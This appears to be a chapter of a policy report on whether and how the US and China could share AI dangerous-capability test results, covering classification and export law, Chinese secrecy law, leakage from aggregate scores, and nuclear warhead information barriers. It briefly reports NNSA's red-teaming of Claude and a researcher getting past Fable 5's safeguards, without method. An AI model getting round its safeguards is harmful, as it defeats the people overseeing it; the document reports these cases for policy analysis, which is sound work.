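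### Who may read it

A security clearance means an agency has judged someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. To read a particular secret, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a *need-to-know*, meaning a lawful government task requires their access to that information.

The need-to-know rule could be awkward for the US–China dialogue, where economic officials have done much of the talking. A Treasury negotiator with a Top Secret clearance could read CAISI's transcripts only if someone decided that the talks required it. The rule also makes mosaic inference harder to prevent, because the few people who have read a test's results may know nothing about the vaccine contracts that a rival could compare them with.

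The United States normally shares classified information with foreign officials by releasing it to their government, not by granting them American clearances. Under the Obama administration's executive order on classified information, an agency may pass on another agency's classified information if the originating agency consents, the President directs it, or a statute or directive allows it. For classified military information, the National Disclosure Policy also requires that the recipient be expected to protect it about as well as the United States does. Britain usually meets that condition, but China almost certainly would not, so an American official would probably declassify a short statement rather than send China a classified report.

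The rules are more helpful for information that a state receives. If China sent test results in confidence, American agencies would have to protect them at least as strictly as China required, and the order presumes that leaking them would harm national security. China's secrecy law also covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party to keep. Each side could therefore punish its own officials for leaking the other's material, which would reduce the danger of terrorists getting it. Neither country's rules would stop the receiving government from studying the material for its own purposes.

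An emergency rule also allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. The rule doesn't exclude foreigners, so it might cover an urgent warning sent through the new incident channel, but it would not cover a routine report that a model had passed a test.

### Secret AI tests in 2026

American testing has become more secretive since the spring. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the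 National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

The White House discussed its evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy had produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly".

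The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres with security clearances as independent assessors. This could reassure Americans but would do little to reassure Beijing, which would see neither the standard nor the assessors' work.

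*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities. Any such ban was incomplete, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 the following month and included scores for American models.

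Secrecy can also leave the public with a garbled account of a test result. In AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but added that it had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had earlier told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". These accounts describe very different levels of ability, and Beijing can read both. A leak does not declassify anything, so if the true result is classified, officials who know it cannot correct the record without permission.

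### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a different rule for nuclear weapons information by defining a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

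Because the definition begins with "all data", no official has to decide that new weapons information is secret. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that lawyers have read the Act to mean that such information is "born classified", even when no government agency created it. An executive order cannot override the Act.

The government tried to enforce this reading in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no clearance and said he had relied on unclassified sources. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret.

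If an AI model trained on public documents worked out part of a nuclear weapon design, its reply would be Restricted Data on the broad reading, even though no one with a clearance had written it. A developer testing its own model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could therefore create secrets that its staff are not allowed to hold. It would also struggle to grade the replies, because the correct answers are classified. Biology has no equivalent rule, so a private group could write and keep the answer key to the Virology Capabilities Test.

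### What the nuclear agency let Anthropic learn

Anthropic dealt with this problem by letting the government do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before.

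Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

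The two sides then had to test the classifier without exposing NNSA's secrets or Anthropic's users. Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that, in a preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If all the errors, 3.8% of the total, came from missing 5.2% of the worrying prompts, then worrying prompts made up about 73% of the set. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm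 rate could be nearly 4%.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when misuse is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 nuclear conversations is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false. Anthropic found false alarms in real use, including some triggered by conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step that summarises several flagged conversations together identified those as harmless.

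Anthropic's account omits NNSA's questions and list of warning signs, as well as the findings from a year of red-teaming. It describes how well a filter sorts conversations, but not whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon if the filter failed, which the Chinese government would want to know.

NNSA showed that a government can turn a secret test into something less secret and still useful, but it was helping an American company it had reason to trust. A list of what worries American weapons experts would be an attention hazard in a rival's hands, and B, unlike NNSA, could not check the list against classified knowledge.

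### Export rules for unclassified results

An unclassified result can still need an export licence. Under American law, sending controlled technical information abroad, even by email, is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a *deemed export*.

The State Department's arms-traffic rules cover *technical data*, which is information needed to design, make, operate or modify items on the US Munitions List. The list includes biological agents modified to cause more casualties. Reference answers about such an agent could be technical data, but general scientific principles taught in schools are not. The State Department's policy is to refuse arms licences for China. A law passed after the Tiananmen Square killings also suspended these licences, though the President can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that it is in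 the national interest to do so.

The Commerce Department's dual-use rules cover civilian goods and technology that could have military uses. They define *technology* as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A test score of 71% contains no information about how to produce anything, so it is very unlikely to qualify. Detailed answers about producing a listed pathogen could qualify, and sending them to China would normally require a licence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that these rules have long covered electronic transmissions of non-public technical data.

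"Non-public" matters because the dual-use rules generally stop applying to unclassified information once someone has published it without restrictions. The arms-traffic rules have a similar exception for information in the public domain. These exceptions make it easy to send Beijing anything already in a developer's public safety report, such as a verdict or an overall score.

The exception for published information has a perverse effect when the material is dangerous. A company might need a licence to send an unpublished answer key privately to Chinese officials, but the dual-use rules might not apply at all if it posted the same answers online, where a terrorist could also read them. Lawmakers wrote the exception to protect open science and free speech, and it doesn't depend on how hazardous a document is. A tester could therefore comply with the export rules and still cause the harm that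 uplift tests are meant to prevent.

Unclassified nuclear technology has its own rules even when it isn't Restricted Data. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations cover unclassified assistance with activities such as reactor work, uranium enrichment and reprocessing. A company needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy to send such technology to China. Public information is also exempt from these rules, so they would affect detailed test questions about enrichment more than a statement that a model had passed the test.

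### When access to a model counts as an export

Instead of sending documents, a developer might let Chinese testers ask its model their own questions. Until June 2026, most export lawyers would have said that this needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which indicated that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

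Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the opposite view in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

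The immediate cause is disputed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reported that an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the response disproportionate. Hoefer mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

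Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on both models. The government imposed, eased and removed a worldwide control in under three weeks without asking Congress.

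The legal basis was doubtful, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mondaq notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked it. But few developers would want to be the test case. A cautious company would now ask Commerce before letting officials from Beijing question a closed model.

### Chinese law

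The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect on 1 May that year. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original definition of a state secret. The Chinese text in the NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated by legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time.

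China's secrecy law has a structure similar to the American one. It sets three levels of secrecy, includes science and technology among the subjects that can contain secrets, and bases access on what a person's work requires. The 2024 revision also requires agencies to guard against leaks that arise when someone combines separate pieces of data, so China too has a rule for mosaic inference. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that new implementing rules require bodies with classification authority to list their secret matters. If a list mentioned AI tests, an official could check whether the results were secret, but foreigners would probably never see the list.

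China also has a lower category, the *work secret*, for sensitive government matters that are not state secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces it to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which requires officials to keep both kinds confidential. An unpublished test report from a state laboratory would fit this category well. The responsible official could truthfully say the report was not a state secret and still refuse to hand it over.

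Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says that the law mainly affects government agencies and businesses with access to state secrets. A private developer that tested its own model might therefore be largely unaffected, as in the United States, but other laws would still apply.

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to *important data*, meaning data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Since March 2024, companies have not had to seek that assessment for data that no authority has identified as important, so an ordinary test score would probably be exempt. The law also bars organisations in China from giving locally stored data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval.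 CAISI is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a Chinese lawyer might worry about what it would pass to the FBI.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and related technical data. Like the American rules, it can apply when someone gives controlled information to a foreigner within the country. It also lets the government require a licence for unlisted items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, and these might include the most dangerous transcripts from an uplift test. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies lists some AI techniques, so an unusual elicitation method could need approval even if it had nothing to do with weapons.

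### Five documents compared

The table sorts five documents by their likely legal treatment. It assumes a biological or chemical test unless it mentions nuclear data.

| Document | Sent from the United States | Sent from China |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Free to send if already public; needs release approval if it comes from a classified test | Free to send if already public; otherwise probably a work secret until an agency approves it |
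| Aggregate score | Same as the verdict, with more caution about unreleased models | Same as the verdict, or a state secret if it comes from a sensitive government project |
| Method note | Usually needs no licence if unclassified, though Commerce could demand one | May be a work secret or a restricted AI technology |
| Question set with answers | May need a dual-use or arms licence; nuclear answers may be Restricted Data | May need an export licence; a state secret if a defence body wrote it |
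| Transcript | Same as the question set, but someone must check every reply | Same as the question set, and possibly important data |

Transcripts are the hardest to clear. An official can approve 200 questions once and reuse the decision, but every new model produces new replies to review. A thousand pages of them could contain a single controlled sentence. The reviewer would need weapons expertise and the right clearance, and few people have both.

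American practice already treats test scores and test questions differently. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale tested about 30 models and announced that they were typically about 50% accurate, with the best at around 67%. The Chinese government can read those scores without anyone applying for an export licence. Scale kept the test data private, mainly so that models could not learn the answers in training.

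### Which barriers an official can lift

Most of the barriers depend on official discretion:

| Barrier | Who can lift it | Does it need a new law or treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American classification | The originating agency or the President | No |
| Dual-use export licence | The Commerce Department | No |
| Arms licence for China | The President, by reporting to Congress, and then the State Department | No |
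| Unclassified nuclear technology | The Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement | No |
| Restricted Data | The Energy Department, if it can declassify the data; otherwise the President | Sharing it undeclassified needs a formal agreement |
| Chinese state and work secrets | The responsible Chinese authorities | No |
| Chinese export and data controls | The relevant ministry or regulator | No |

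If an international body held the material, its own secrecy rules and the laws of its host country would apply as well.

Restricted Data is the main exception. The Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bars the United States from sharing weapon design data as part of civil nuclear cooperation. It allows sharing through military cooperation only with countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence with the United States, which include Britain but not China.

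Another route might allow sharing with China. PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2164* explains that the Energy and Defense Departments may share nuclear data with another country to verify a treaty, account for weapons or fissile material, or set international classification rules. The President must first find that sharing would serve both countries' security without unreasonable risk, and the two governments need a formal cooperation agreement, which Congress can review and block. Washington and Beijing have no treaty on AI weapons tests to verify. If they signed one, lawyers would have to decide whether a provision written for nuclear arms control covers a chatbot's output.

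It is simpler to leave the nuclear data out. A finding such as "The model gave no meaningful help" contains no design information, and the Energy Department could probably approve it for release. To share the test questions behind that finding, the department would have to either declassify them for everyone or use the treaty route.

A government tester might also need the developer's permission. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information unless the law authorises it. If CAISI tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the developer could object to sharing even an unclassified score.

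The law gives both governments wide discretion to exchange verdicts and scores, but individual officials have less. A US federal employee who knowingly gives classified information to a Chinese official without authorisation can go to prison, while one who wrongly classifies a harmless score risks a reprimand or, at worst, dismissal. Most officials will therefore withhold a score unless somebody senior has approved the exchange in writing.

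## Reporting only aggregate results

Officials can clear a verdict or a score for release far more easily than a transcript, so a state that decides to tell its rival something will probably start with these summary results. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, publishes summary conclusions rather than its inspectors' measurements, and the public account of NNSA's tests on Claude leaves out what the testers found. A single aggregate report protects the test material well, but a series of them protects it less. Even one report can leave B unable to tell what the result means.

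### How much each kind of report can reveal

Suppose A's test has 200 questions and A marks each reply right or wrong. A could send a verdict, a risk band such as low, medium, high or critical, the total score, or a separate total for each of five categories of 40 questions. Sending the result for each question would go beyond aggregate reporting.

Information theory measures the information content of these reports in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, and a report with N possible forms carries at most log₂ N bits.

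| Report | Possible forms | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Risk band, with four bands | 4 | 2 bits |
| Total score out of 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| Five category totals out of 40 | 41⁵, about 116 million | 26.8 bits |
| Item-level results | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

Most reports carry less than the maximum amount of information. If B is already 95% sure that A will report a pass, the verdict carries about 0.3 bits on average.

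B can usually infer little about any one question from a total score. For example, about 2 × 10⁴² different patterns of right and wrong replies add up to 40 out of 200. Extreme scores are the exception. If A reports 0 out of 200, B knows that the model got every question wrong, which is all that the item-level results would have shown. A harmless model might well score close to zero on a test with open-ended questions.

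### Why bits do not measure damage

A bit count measures how many possibilities a report rules out, but not whether anyone could use the report to do harm. A list of which of 200 questions a model answered correctly can hold up to 200 bits, yet it is nearly useless to a terrorist who has never seen the questions. If A reports that an unreleased model failed its test, the report holds only one bit, but B learns that A has something dangerous and perhaps worth stealing. An official who released every report under 10 bits would release the one-bit report and withhold the list.

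The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers generally publish their headline findings, but it similarly warns that a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness.

The damage also depends on what the reader already has, such as a transcript to match with the item-level results or a good guess at the category names.

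### How totals leak over time

Suppose A reports that a model scored 40 out of 200, or 20%. Months later, A retires a category of 10 questions, rescores the same replies without it and reports 32 out of 190, or about 17%. The model now looks slightly safer. By comparing the two reports, B can see that removing 10 questions removed 8 correct replies, so the model must have scored 8 out of 10 in the retired category.

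Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls this *disclosure by differencing*. It is concerned that someone could expose a single person by comparing two slightly different census tables. For the same reason, small changes to a test reveal the most. If A retired one question at a time and sent a new total after each change, B would learn the result for every question removed.

The subtraction is exact only because A rescored the same replies. If A had run the model again, some of the other replies would probably have changed too, and B could not have separated the two effects.

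In this example, B had good reason to want the leaked information. The total of 20% looked reassuring even though the model scored 80% in one category. A could have warned B honestly by reporting the highest category score without naming the category. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a related point about repeated runs of a test, where it expects the maximum score to matter as well as the average because one dangerous reply may be enough to cause harm.

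Scores reveal the correct answers faster if B can choose what A marks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which entrants see the test questions but not the answers, and can submit their own answers repeatedly. An entrant who changes one answer and sees the score rise has learned that the new answer is right. A would run the same risk if it gave B the questions and offered to mark the answers from B's models.

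Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new, rounded score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. They designed the rule to keep rankings accurate, but it also limits what each attempt reveals. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of entries, so it is ten times as large with 10,000 entries as with 100. Over the same range, the upper limit Blum and Hardt proved for their method's error grows by only about 26%.

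### Rounding, noise and fixed dates

A can make subtraction less informative by sending less precise totals or fewer of them. The table applies several methods to the retired category, assuming B knows the test shrank from 200 questions to 190.

| What A sends | What B can infer about the ten retired questions | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals: 40 of 200, then 32 of 190 | 8 right | None |
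| Nearest whole percent: 20%, then 17% | 6 to 8 right | Score off by up to 0.5 points |
| Nearest 5 percent: 20%, then 15% | 2 to 10 right | Score off by up to 2.5 points |
| A random number from −5 to +5 added to each total: 38 of 200, then 33 of 190 | 0 to 10 right | Score off by up to 2.6 points |
| One total per model, on fixed dates: 40 of 200 | Nothing from subtraction | Delay, and no later corrections |

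Rounding results to the nearest whole percent barely helps, but rounding to the nearest 5 hides almost everything. Governments already use rounding this way. The British Ministry of Defence's *Disclosure control and rounding policy* (2024) lists rounding among the methods for protecting published statistics, and threats to security among the reasons for doing so.

Rounding loses B little precision, because a score from a few hundred questions is already imprecise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions is 74% to 89%. A's model scored 40 out of 200, so its margin is about 5.5 points either way, more than twice the largest rounding error.

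Rounding causes more trouble near a threshold. If A sets its danger threshold at 21%, B can't tell from a rounded 20% which side the model is on. A would also have to tell B which side it is on, and B could combine that with the rounded score to narrow down the true score.

Random noise gives similar protection, but A must use the same noise whenever it repeats a result. If A added fresh noise each time, B could average the reports and recover the true figure. ONS avoided this in the 2021 census by tying the noise to the underlying records, so that anyone who asked for the same table again got the same numbers. The method changed about 14% of the counts in a typical table.

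The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) generally prefers adding random noise to rounding. In a 2024 comparison, it found that rounding to the nearest 5 and suppressing counts below ten distorted a set of census tables about ten times as much as adding noise did. But much of that distortion came from suppressing small counts, and a test total of 40 would not be suppressed under that rule.

Between rivals, rounding seems better than adding noise. B knows the exact range in which the true score lies, and A can't choose whether to round up or down. With noise, B has to trust that A drew −5 at random and didn't choose it to make the model look safer.

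Fixed reporting dates prevent subtraction altogether if A also promises to send only one total per model. This promise does not make the totals less precise, but A could not correct a score if some questions later proved faulty. If A reports every six months, B might also wait almost that long to hear about a model that A finished just after a reporting date. At the pace CAISI measured for American models, six months of progress multiplies the odds of solving a given task by more than six.

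Statisticians can also pool results. *Data management in official statistics policy*, a British government document, describes combining three years of figures so that readers cannot tell which year a person belongs to. A could similarly send an average for several models. But B is worried about the most dangerous model, and an average could hide its result.

### Existing rules for what testers should share

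Several organisations have sorted test information by how widely testers should share it, but they considered sharing with colleagues, allies and the public, not with rival states.

The Frontier Model Forum based its three tiers on discussions among its member companies and outside experts. The public gets the research question, general methods, headline findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, can also see full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model, private question sets and training data go only to those who need them to deal with the risk. The Chinese government is almost certainly outside an American developer's trusted network, so under this scheme it would get only the public information.

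The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, as in a no-uplift finding. They argue that outsiders need the details to assess the claim, and that the details are less hazardous if the tester has already checked that the ability is absent. But if the test missed a real ability, the details could show an attacker where to look.

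If a model crosses a danger threshold, by contrast, the Forum expects that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. That is sensible for a single report, but in a regular exchange, if A sends ten pages after every pass and one paragraph after a fail, B will recognise a fail by the report's length. To prevent this, A would have to use the same format for both, and so leave out of its pass reports anything it would be unwilling to reveal after a fail.

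In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell the other members of their international network. She puts testing standards, software and definitions of AI incidents among the "No Brainers". Her "Gray Area" contains detailed testing methods and most results, which she says the institutes should judge case by case. Her "High Trust" information, which they should not share with the whole network by default, includes results sent before release and access to unreleased models.

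Timing therefore matters as much as content in Thurnherr's scheme, because the same result moves from High Trust to the Gray Area once the developer releases the model. A government that keeps a model for its own agencies may never release it, in which case the result would stay in High Trust, the strictest category, indefinitely. Thurnherr was writing about partners, and A would presumably be stricter with a rival. It might refuse to share even some results in her Gray Area.

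The Canadian guide from ISED, by contrast, recommends as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for data sets with dangerous content, methods for getting past safeguards, and questions that developers could use to train their models. Instead of releasing a dangerous data set, the tester should explain how it built and checked the questions and describe them well enough for readers to assess the results. It could also write artificial examples. ISED advises testers to consider what readers could infer from whatever they release, which would include anything readers could work out by subtraction.

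ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer, so it has no category for a rival government. Treating a rival as a member of the public may be too strict. Since B also wants to keep weapons information from terrorists and can punish officials who leak it, A could reasonably send B somewhat more than it publishes, at least where the main danger is terrorism rather than B itself.

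### Whether B can tell what A tested

A bare score can mislead even a careful reader. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the STREAM criteria. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better at virology.

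Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This suggested that the model had reached expert level, whereas Google DeepMind's comparison had shown only that it improved on its predecessors. The comparison with experts was slightly unfair to them because they had taken the harder version of the virology test.

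The scores also don't show what a test covered. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to reason and plan, or how detailed its answers had to be. None of the three reports contained an example question or a full account of elicitation. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and a government writing to a rival would have stronger reasons to omit such details.

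A bare verdict has the same weakness, but more severely. "No meaningful uplift in biology" could be A's honest summary of a test that covered only bacteria, or of one where nobody tried hard to get the model to pass. B still wouldn't know the miss rate that the earlier Bayes calculation depended on, so the verdict should change B's estimate very little.

### What A can add at little risk

A can make a total much easier to interpret without sending any test material. The table's last column is a judgement based on the leaks described in earlier sections.

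| Addition | What B learns | What A gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Number and format of questions | How precise the score is, and whether guessing could explain it | Little, if A omits the count for each category |
| Human baseline | Whether 20% is a novice's score or an expert's | Little |
| Score of a model that B can also run | How the test rates a model B knows | The gap between that model and A's |
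| Hours spent on elicitation | Whether A made a serious effort | Much less than the methods themselves |
| Limitations and exclusions | Which fields the finding does not cover | Possibly some biodefence priorities |
| Threshold set before the test | Whether A changed its standard to get a pass | How much risk A accepts |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing scores with human or AI baselines because a reader otherwise can't tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. It also recommends that testers define the scope of a test and acknowledge what they left out. The guidance is public, so the Chinese government could follow it too.

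A baseline is most useful if A decides beforehand what it will conclude from the comparison. In an invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers in advance that it will treat a lower score by the model as strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, and that it will run more tests if the model scores higher. This asymmetry makes sense because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

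Elicitation is harder to summarise. The Forum's experts disagreed on whether to publish the techniques, so the Forum suggests that developers could report the number of hours they spent or general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Hours reveal less than computing budgets would. But 500 hours of poor prompting may elicit less than 50 hours of good prompting, and B cannot confirm how many hours were spent.

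A also has to be careful about what it leaves out, since B may read an omission as a clue to A's priorities. A could list every item in a standard public scheme and mark the ones it tested, though a blank next to an unusual item would still attract attention. A has no settled format to copy. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

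STREAM lets a developer show an independent body the details that are too sensitive to publish, and include that body's statement in the report. B could learn from the statement whether the questions were relevant and the elicitation was thorough, which it could not learn from rounded or averaged results. STREAM's example of a suitable body is a government AI safety or security institute. A statement from such an institute may satisfy the public, but B would have less reason to trust it because one part of A's government would be vouching for another.

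## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspection

If both states trusted a machine, A could let it examine the secret test and show B only the answer, instead of asking an institute to vouch for the test. Arms control has a similar dilemma, because an inspector has to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues write in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* that this paradox has challenged arms control for more than five decades. American nuclear laboratories have worked on machines for this kind of inspection since 1988.

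Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and attributing an agreed number of warheads to them. But future treaties may limit every warhead, including those in storage, as Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Inspectors would then have to check sealed containers. A country that had promised to dismantle 100 warheads could fill them with dummies and keep the real warheads.

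The host can't simply open the containers, even for an inspector it trusts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the ban also covers help given to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors would learn whatever the host showed them.

### Attributes and templates

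In an *attribute check*, a machine measures the object and compares the results with thresholds both sides have agreed on. A Russian-built prototype called AVNG checked whether the container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether it had the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The machine would give the same answer for 2.1 kg as for 20 kg, so the inspector would not learn how much plutonium the design uses.

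The host also knows the thresholds, so it knows exactly which fakes will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. A plain 2.1 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three of AVNG's checks. Checking more attributes makes a fake harder to build. In August 2000, American experts at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a machine that checked six, including the plutonium's age and whether it was symmetrical.

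In a *template check*, the machine records a fingerprint of the object, usually from the gamma rays it gives off, and compares it with the fingerprint of a reference warhead. The fingerprint can consist of only 16 numbers, as in a system from Sandia National Laboratories (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). A fake has to match the whole fingerprint, so template checks are generally harder to cheat. They can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. In a blind trial, a machine from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components.

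But a template works only if the reference warhead is real, because a dummy reference would let every matching dummy pass. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles, where a country would have good reason to keep real ones. Someone must also store the secret fingerprint between inspections. An attribute machine stores no such secret, and inspectors can test it with unclassified material.

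### Two parties and one machine

Both methods need an *information barrier*, a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed result, usually a green or red light. Even these lights can reveal the secret if the inspector can keep changing what they test for. Suppose the object contains between 0 and 10 kg of plutonium and the inspector can reset the mass threshold after each measurement. The inspector could find the mass to within about 10 g in ten measurements by halving the remaining range each time. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

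The host wants to be sure the machine has no *side channel*, such as a faint radio signal that carries the raw measurements to the inspector. Checking for this is called *certification*. The inspector wants to be sure the machine has no *trapdoor*, a hidden feature that turns the light green for a dummy warhead. Checking for this is called *authentication*.

Satisfying both the host and the inspector is difficult because each side's precautions worry the other. The host will want to keep the machine before an inspection, which gives the host time to tamper with it. Giving the inspector freer access beforehand would make it easier for the inspector to hide a transmitter inside. After the machine has measured a real warhead, the host will not want the inspector to take the machine away and open it.

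Random selection helps the inspector detect whether the host has rigged the inspection equipment. Suppose the host builds ten identical machines. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine home before any of them has been near a warhead. If the host has rigged one machine, there is a 90% chance that the inspector takes it home and can look for the trapdoor. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector takes home nine rigged machines. American laboratories used random selection for a prototype they built between 2005 and 2008. They also bought ordinary commercial parts "blind", so that a supplier would have less chance to tamper with them.

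### The Trilateral Initiative

On 17 September 1996 in Vienna, the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the most serious attempt to put an information barrier into use, according to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023). They wanted the IAEA to permanently monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes, so that neither country could put the material back into weapons.

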